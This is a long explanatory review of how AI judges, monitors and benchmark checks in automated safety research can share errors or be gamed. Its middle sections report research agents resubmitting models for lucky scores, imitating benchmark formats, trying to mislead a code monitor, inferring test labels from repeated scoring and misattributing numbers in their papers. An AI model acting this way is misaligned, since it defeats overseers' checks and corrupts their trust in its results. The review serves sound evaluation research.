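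The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 percentage points. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the "right" answer is sometimes doubtful. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

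Other studies have found similar losses on different tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. Their main panel used five small open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), each with two prompts, and they compared it with leading commercial models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product descriptions for online shops. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates.

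| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges, from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
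| 30 estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

A laboratory that ignores this will be too confident in its results. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of replies, it has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of their data. The difference between the two sides was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the samples when the test counted every vote separately, but in 52 per cent when it counted each pair once.

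The formula measures how much averaging reduces error, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. The panel in *SynthAVE* counted as 2.6 judges but still beat each of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. However, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

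### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, such pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

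Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues report the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also takes the models' confidence into account. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the trend has continued, since leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models.

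Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10 per cent of the reference labels and found little effect on the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, and the same number of mistakes in the key would matter more for leading models that were wrong on only 8 per cent.

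Shared errors also affect judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and the more capable Llama 3.1 70B as 67 per cent correct. A judge with the same false belief as the model that wrote an answer will mark that answer right, even if it has no preference for that model's style.

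The correlation for a given pair of models depends on the task. In Kohli's study, Claude and Gemini models had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but it measured how far replies drifted from what they should have been rather than errors in judging, and it may have used different models. A laboratory therefore has to measure how independent two models are on the kind of decision it wants them to make.

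Models may share the most errors on new problems. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts of events. The correlation between their errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. The paper suggests that the models all fall back on similar general odds when they know nothing specific. Some of the rise may instead come from surprising events, which any sensible forecaster would get wrong. But if the paper's explanation is right, agreement between judges will be most misleading on new safety problems, where the laboratory has few known answers to check them against.

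### Choosing judges for their differences

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But part of this independence came from the small models' many extra errors. Independence alone doesn't make a selector useful, since a coin flip is also independent of every judge.

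On the main data set, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies, although those three counted as only 1.4 judges. On a second set, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the three leading models 68.0 per cent. The second set has only 300 pairs, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that variety helps more when even the best judges are often wrong.

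A laboratory can also choose judges for accuracy and independence together. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with the five or seven most accurate models from a pool of 32 and tried replacing one or two of them. In every case, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and greatly increased its effective size. The models removed were among the six most accurate and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the strong models' judgments had overlapped. Because the gains in accuracy are so small, a laboratory should confirm them on fresh cases before relying on a panel chosen this way.

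### Ten papers with the same conclusion

The same problem arises when a laboratory combines research results. Bowkis and colleagues consider a laboratory that has to assess whether its next model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the model isn't scheming. If the laboratory treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But the papers may all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong. The final assessment can then be wrong even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

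Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the example below uses invented ones to show how large the effect can be. Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. One "safe" report doubles the odds that the model is safe, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten papers report "safe" whatever the truth. The reports then multiply the odds by

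(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) = 0.1966 / 0.1001 ≈ 2

| Chance of a shared flaw | Ten reports multiply the odds by | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 99% |
| 1% | 12 | 92% |
| 10% | 2 | 66% |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw removes nine-tenths of the apparent evidence. If the chance is 10 per cent, ten papers provide about as much evidence as one paper known to be sound.

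An eleventh paper of the same kind, also reporting "safe", would lower the multiplier on the odds that the model is safe from 1.96 to 1.77. Ten sound papers about a safe model would all agree only 11 per cent of the time, so unanimity suggests that something is wrong. Starting from even odds, ten reports of "safe" raise the probability that the flaw is present from 10 to 67 per cent. If two of the ten had reported "unsafe", the laboratory could rule out this flaw, and the ten reports together would multiply the odds by 28. A further report of "safe" from a paper that can't have the flaw, perhaps because it uses a different theory and method, would double the odds again.

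These results assume a flaw that dictates every verdict. A flaw that only made "safe" somewhat more likely would do less damage, and two dissenting papers would not rule it out. The laboratory also has to estimate the chance of a flaw it hasn't identified, and the table shows how much its conclusion depends on that guess.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared uncertainty to agents that may have the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and assumptions and methods common to the whole field. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal it, because three or more papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, which are easier to compare, but it would then have to trust whoever picked them.

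People's research shares assumptions too, as the group selection models did. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research may be worse in this respect, and studies of simpler tasks provide some evidence for that. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77, whereas the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, about twice the figure for the models. But he took the human majority's answer as correct, so his comparison could not have detected mistakes that most people make. Results from forecasters and annotators also don't show how similar ten alignment researchers' errors would be, since the researchers have usually read the same papers.

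### What outside evaluators would add

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would have a different employer from the researchers they check. They might also see evidence that the companies don't publish, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

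Outside checks are still rare in automated research. Of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed, nine ran a closed loop of proposing, testing and revising. Only one had external validation within the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

The new evaluators' independence will depend on the technical, managerial and financial criteria in IEEE 1012. If the company pays them, chooses what they examine or can delay their report, they will have little managerial or financial independence. If they have both but rerun the company's attacks and score the replies with its judge model, they will probably repeat the company's technical errors. They could add more by writing their own attacks, interviewing users and reading a sample of replies themselves, even if they covered far fewer cases than the company.

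## How is an automated research run checked?

The laboratory's own checks determine many of the results that an outside evaluator sees from an automated research run. Chen and colleagues describe such checks in unusual detail in their August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. Teams of five agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on small open-weight models for up to 48 hours. They produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could rerun by hand, so programs and other models did most of the checking.

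### Checks before the training

Each agent first writes a short paper about its method, without any results. The paper gives the reasons for the method, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then freezes the text and later shows it next to the score, so the agent can't change its account to fit the outcome. Suppose an agent tries to make the assistant stand by facts when users dispute them, but the assistant improves only in its honesty about users' poems. If the agent wrote the paper afterwards, it could claim that this honesty was its aim, and readers would mistake luck for a successful prediction. Freezing helps less if the paper is so vague that several outcomes would fit it.

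Next, a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark questions, or on text written by the agent or by a larger model. A small model can become less sycophantic by imitating Claude's answers, but that improvement would come from the quality of those answers and wouldn't show that the agent had found a good method.

A second monitor compares the code with the paper. Suppose the paper describes only adding examples of polite disagreement, but the code also trains the assistant to give shorter replies. The improvement might be real, but anyone who built on the paper could attribute it to the wrong change. The monitor also rejects a paper that omits a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covers one exact version of the code, and the scoring program rejects any other, so an agent can't get a harmless version approved and then run something else.

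### Checks on the score

The agent submits a trained model, not a set of answers. A separate program runs the model on the test questions and returns only overall scores. The agent knows which benchmarks count and how the untrained model did on each, but the operating system stops it from reading the questions, since it might otherwise train the model to memorize the answers. Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code from its heuristics for much the same reason.

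For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the program works out how much of the gap to a perfect score the method has closed:

*c* = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

It then combines the *k* benchmarks with a geometric mean:

total = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

The total score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three benchmarks. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark therefore scores zero overall, so an agent can't win by solving only the easy part of the problem. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3 per cent on another, but its total was 26.4 per cent, which implies only about 8 per cent on the third. An ordinary average would have given it about 36 per cent.

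Chen and colleagues also tried scoring teams on a single benchmark. One team working on prompt injection closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark it could see. On two others it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but on the tests it hadn't seen, the average change for its winner was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither experiment compared the geometric mean with an ordinary average, so the results support using several benchmarks but not any particular way of combining them.

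A method could still fit all the visible benchmarks without changing the model's behaviour more widely. To catch this, the study kept one benchmark hidden for each kind of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, this was a set of new conversations where users start from a false premise and push back over several turns. The leading method on each of the ten leaderboards beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were harder tests than others. The one for prompt injection moved from short texts to agents with tools, while the one for power-seeking used new games from the same collection as a visible benchmark.

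The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to study further. This made it a validation set, meaning data used to choose a winner, and the winner's score on such data tends to be too high. They therefore needed a test that had played no part in any choice, and used the Petri audit with new scenarios and conversations of one, three or five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation. An audit like this can catch a method that works only on benchmark-style questions.

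Finally, Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, some from a different developer. The improvements on the hidden benchmarks persisted, so the agents had not merely exploited a quirk of one small model. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and leading commercial models are probably much larger.

### Where the checks are weak

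Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent that wrote the methods and the monitor that approved them. If it misclassifies some kinds of benchmark copying as legitimate, the agent may copy a benchmark and the monitor may approve it. The Petri audits have a similar weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. If it doesn't classify overpraise as sycophancy, it will seldom provoke overpraise and may not mark it down when it occurs. The laboratory could have another company's model rescore the stored conversations, but this would only help correct the scoring. Testing for overpraise that Sonnet seldom provokes requires new conversations from another source.

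The study also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, measured by 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method failed if the 95 per cent interval around its score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. This rule is lenient because, on a 200-question test with scores around 70 per cent, a method fails only if it scores nearly 13 points below the untrained model. The standard error at that score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points, so each interval extends about 6.4 points each way.

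Chen and colleagues put the check's detection limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that it can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop passed the check on its own, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. A laboratory could detect smaller drops by using more questions, or by comparing the two models' answers question by question, since both are given the same questions.

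Leaving out a check can change which method scores best. In a separate week-long run, agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters against ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The highest-scoring version scored 48.02 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best version that passed every check scored 21.61. A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, and 69 of the 73 versions that failed a check in this run failed the one for excessive refusals. Chen and colleagues had thought of that check in advance, but a laboratory can't check for a side effect nobody has considered.

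After the main runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for attempts to cheat. It confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent.

| What the agent did | Cases (some fall under more than one heading) |
|---|---|
| Submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Built training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
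| Tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan | 8 |

Only one of these 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result. This is reassuring about the cheating the monitor could detect, but it doesn't show how much the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

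### The best of 150

One of the agents that resubmitted a model called the practice "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Luck can also determine which method tops a leaderboard when no agent cheats. Every score contains some error, from the choice of test questions, the randomness of training or the judge's mistakes, and the top method is likely to be one whose error raised its score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score is too high because it was the best of roughly 150. To estimate this bias, suppose all 150 methods are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one method's error is below *z* standard errors, the chance that all 150 errors are below *z* is Φ(*z*)¹⁵⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954, or *z* ≈ 2.6, so the top score will typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high.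 If the standard error is 3 points, nearly 8 points of the winner's apparent improvement are due to chance.

| Equally good methods | Typical error of the top score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Real methods differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the methods' true scores and *σ* the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow normal distributions, the winner of 150 methods will score about 2.6 × √(*σ*² + *τ*²) above the average, and luck will account for *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of that lead. With *σ* = 3 and *τ* = 4, the winner leads the average by 13 points, of which about 4.7 are luck.

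Testing the winner on fresh data removes the bias, because the new error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Repeating the original test isn't enough, because the winner may have been lucky in which questions the test contained. Even choosing among a few finalists on the fresh data brings back a little of the bias, since the best of three equally good methods will typically score about 0.8 standard errors too high. It therefore matters that nobody used the Petri audit to choose a method.

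Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down two of the leaderboards. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle was about as safe as the winner. Luck may have decided much of the order in the top half, or the audit may have been too coarse to show real differences there. Four methods on each of two leaderboards are too few to tell. If the pattern is general, a laboratory would lose little by choosing from the top half on other grounds, such as which method least harms the model's ability to follow instructions.

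In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it used the Petri audit as its score, which left no unused test. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65 per cent is probably too high because the agent had been selecting for a high score on that same audit. A second audit, written by someone else, would show how much of the improvement is real.

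### Agents with unlimited scoring

The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues shows what can happen when agents can ask for as many scores as they like. In its research problem, training a strong model on a weaker one's answers, the weaker model stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

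(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent closes half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine agents reached 0.97 within five days.

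The agents had the test questions but not the answers. They could submit predictions as many times as they liked, and they received a score each time. They found several shortcuts, mostly on separate mathematics and coding tasks. They exploited patterns in the data that happened to predict the right answer, kept whichever random starting point scored best, worked out test labels from the scores, and got the answers to coding tasks without using the weak model's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

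Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set. They had included test questions from other sources, but on the mathematics and coding tasks these didn't expose the shortcuts, because methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on them too. The same could happen in the sycophancy project. If mistaken users in the training conversations always write "I'm quite sure", the assistant may learn to resist that phrase. Testing on new conversations will not reveal this if the users in them also write it.

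The researchers ran the search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit, then tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both tasks, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's own untrained answers, which were much worse there.

Wen and colleagues also tested one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the search, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The method may still be useful, but its high score in the search poorly predicted its effect in production.

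The August design fixed some of these problems. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't work out the labels one at a time. They could still submit many methods, and 26 of them tried the same model again in the hope of a better result.

### Tracing the numbers in a report

Even if a run is sound, the report may describe it wrongly. Suppose an agent writes that proposal seven cut sycophantic replies to 12 per cent. The files contain that figure, but it is the result for proposal three, or for the attacks the agent used for training instead of the held-out ones.

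Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied how often this happens. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems, mainly in physics, chemistry and scientific machine learning. The benchmark's judge model had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. Most of the failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. The judge rarely recorded open cheating, such as using leaked test data.

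People then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The agents had rarely invented them. An automatic check that looks for the reported number anywhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, and tests nearby decoy numbers to see how easily a wrong value could have matched. The program certified 85 of the claims, and people could trace 78 of those to the right source. But it would certify only about 23 of every 100 claims. People could trace more than half of the claims it left uncertified, so roughly 44 to 55 of the remaining 77 would be sound. A laboratory can therefore use the program to reduce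 the number of claims checked by hand, but should not treat uncertified claims as false. A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

The pass rate here also depends on which model is the judge. When a model from another company regraded 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge had. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so in this small sample the ranking was more reliable than the pass rate.

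A reported number can also mislead even when it comes from the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, reported the best result on each data set, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Correcting for this selection removed most of the claimed improvement. Tracing the reported numbers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the runs did produce them. A reader would have needed the complete list of runs, and most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed don't release the records this requires.

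### Planting errors to test a reviewer

If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a paper, the paper may be sound or the reviewer may have missed its errors. Reviewers can be tested on papers with known errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. For instance, a blatant citation error reversed the conclusion of the cited paper. The reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper, to measure how often they raised false alarms.

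The table gives the share of planted errors that five of the twelve reviewing systems found in the astrophysics papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
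| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% |

With the same short prompt, three leading models differed by almost 50 percentage points. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent, so the better reviewers were not just flagging everything. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, did best on numerical errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to open the cited papers. It found far more citation errors than any other system in astrophysics but had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature well. Two small models trained specifically on conference reviews found almost nothing in either field.

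A laboratory can use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewer misses. If the reviewer finds 60 per cent of the planted errors and six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, four of which it missed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that somebody could point to in the text and check objectively, which excludes flaws such as choosing the wrong research question.

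The laboratory could test the cheating monitor in the August study the same way, by inserting known cases of cheating into stored records and counting how many the monitor finds. If it found 70 per cent of them, the 39 confirmed cases would suggest about 56 in all. Chen and colleagues recommend borrowing from the field of AI control, which tests monitoring against models that act as deliberate cheats. Such cases would probably be harder to spot than the cheating in their own runs.

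### Asking the people who posed the question

Some faults are visible only to someone who knows the problem well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

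The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped their ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables relied on what its reviewer called "proof by example": it tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would.

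Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents withdrew their more attractive claims when the experiments failed, and they supplied a script that reproduced every number. A code monitor or a program that traces numbers might well have passed both papers, because the faults were in the choice of experiments and what the agents concluded from them.

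The agents had warnings. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and across fifteen rounds of revision that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the human reviewers' criticisms, including the one about the six signals, but listed them among lots of minor points. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

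This result doesn't show that the model is a good reviewer, even if it is a bad researcher. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. They could test whether the model does this by also giving it the original authors' papers, without saying who wrote them.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already chosen their own way to answer the question, which may have made them harsher. Blind review can also be inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, but progress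 will be slow because each paper takes an expert on its question days to review.

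## When is independent selection not worth its cost?

An expert may need days to review one paper by an automated researcher, while a team of five agents can produce about 150 training methods in two days. If a laboratory makes the agents wait for the expert, it loses most of the speed it wanted from automation. It may also gain little, because people often disagree about untested research and a quick experiment would settle many of these disagreements.

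### Do agents need researchers' ideas?

The best evidence for leaving the choice to agents comes from the August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for addressing seven of the ten, and a second expert checked each idea. Chen and colleagues then turned every idea into a training method, ran it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

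On all seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking only 6.4 hours on average. For three of the problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

The ideas didn't help as starting points either. In 30 new runs, the agents had to begin by implementing one researcher's idea faithfully, and could then improve or abandon it. In 30 other runs on the same problems, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, teams without a human idea scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

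In the study, an hour of a researcher's time cost $150 and an hour of an agent's model use cost about $4. Based on these results, a laboratory could reasonably stop paying researchers to tell its agents where to start.

But the researchers had one attempt at each idea and couldn't adjust it after seeing a score. The agents' winner was the best of about 150 methods, so luck probably raised its score. The scoring rule also made a single attempt risky, because a method gets zero overall unless it improves every benchmark. An agent that gets zero can change a setting and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

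The 30 runs without a researcher's idea still drew on human ideas, since every team read a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although they ran each version only once. The experiment therefore suggests that a researcher's idea adds little when a team has already read such a survey.

People had also done a lot of selecting before the agents started. The agents worked towards published benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 replies from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. In some runs they also checked for excessive refusals. When a team working on jailbreaks was scored only on the StrongREJECT benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 95.2 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 43.1 per cent for those that passed. Without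 the check, the highest-scoring model would probably have been one that refused almost everything.

The benchmarks and checks were independent selectors, because they weren't built around the agents' ideas and the agents couldn't change them. The study is good evidence against paying people to choose among ideas before a cheap test, but it gives no reason to drop the independent test. It also provides little evidence about problems that have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new, or were too minor in weaker models, for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and agents would then have no score to improve.

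### Research taste and variety

A common objection to automated research is that models lack taste, the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply in their April 2026 study that if results are the only measure of taste, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". For example, they say that estimating the probability that each of the weaker model's labels is correct sounds like an elegant approach to their problem, but simple self-distillation might work better.

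The value of good taste depends on the price of a test. Suppose one approach in 50 works. A laboratory that tests 150 approaches has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If good taste doubled the success rate to one in 25, the laboratory would need only 75 tests for the same chance. That saves $750 if a test costs $10, and $4.5 million if it costs $60,000.

Researchers' taste can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. A shortlist drawn up by the researchers might have left those directions out.

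They also found that too much human control over the agents' work made the agents do worse. During development, they tried a fixed workflow in which an agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a quick trial, trained the model fully and analysed the results, but agents did better without one. The fixed steps led agents to start full training before checking the assumption behind an idea, whereas agents without a workflow often designed a small experiment to check it first. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

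An independent selector may not know why an experiment failed. Wen and colleagues discuss evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and alters ideas based only on their scores. If an idea fails because training became unstable, the program may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training logs can correct the training settings and run the experiment again. An independent selector therefore needs access to the proposer's records, or it may reject good ideas that were badly implemented.

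Still, the April team that kept exploring did so because Wen and colleagues had given each agent a different direction. Varied subjects don't guarantee good methods, though. In *IdeaTaste*, the models' proposals could draw on the literature as widely as a research community does, but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches the community went on to pursue.

Models seem to have little taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices between ways of continuing a project. On research projects they averaged about 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. If the agents in the August study were no better at choosing in advance, their success came mostly from testing many methods. That can make up for a lack of taste only if the laboratory has a good test and can afford to run it often.

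### How reliable are human reviewers?

The safety researchers who rated proposals for the TASTE benchmark often disagreed, but there were only ten of them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of ratings, 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. Average values ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

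Single reviewers are less reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a value of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers, if *ρ* is the reliability of one:

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.26, eight reviewers reach 0.74 and nine reach 0.76, so a funder would need nine to pass the threshold. Other published values of *ρ* imply between 6 and 15 reviewers.

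Better reviewers might not solve the problem. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement at the Norwegian funders. Most of the variation was specific to an application or unexplained, and reviewers the funders had chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Even perfect agreement would not show that the reviewers were right. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an evidence review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

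Reviewers sometimes agree more than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per application, who scored applications to a European Union research programme, even before they met to discuss their scores.

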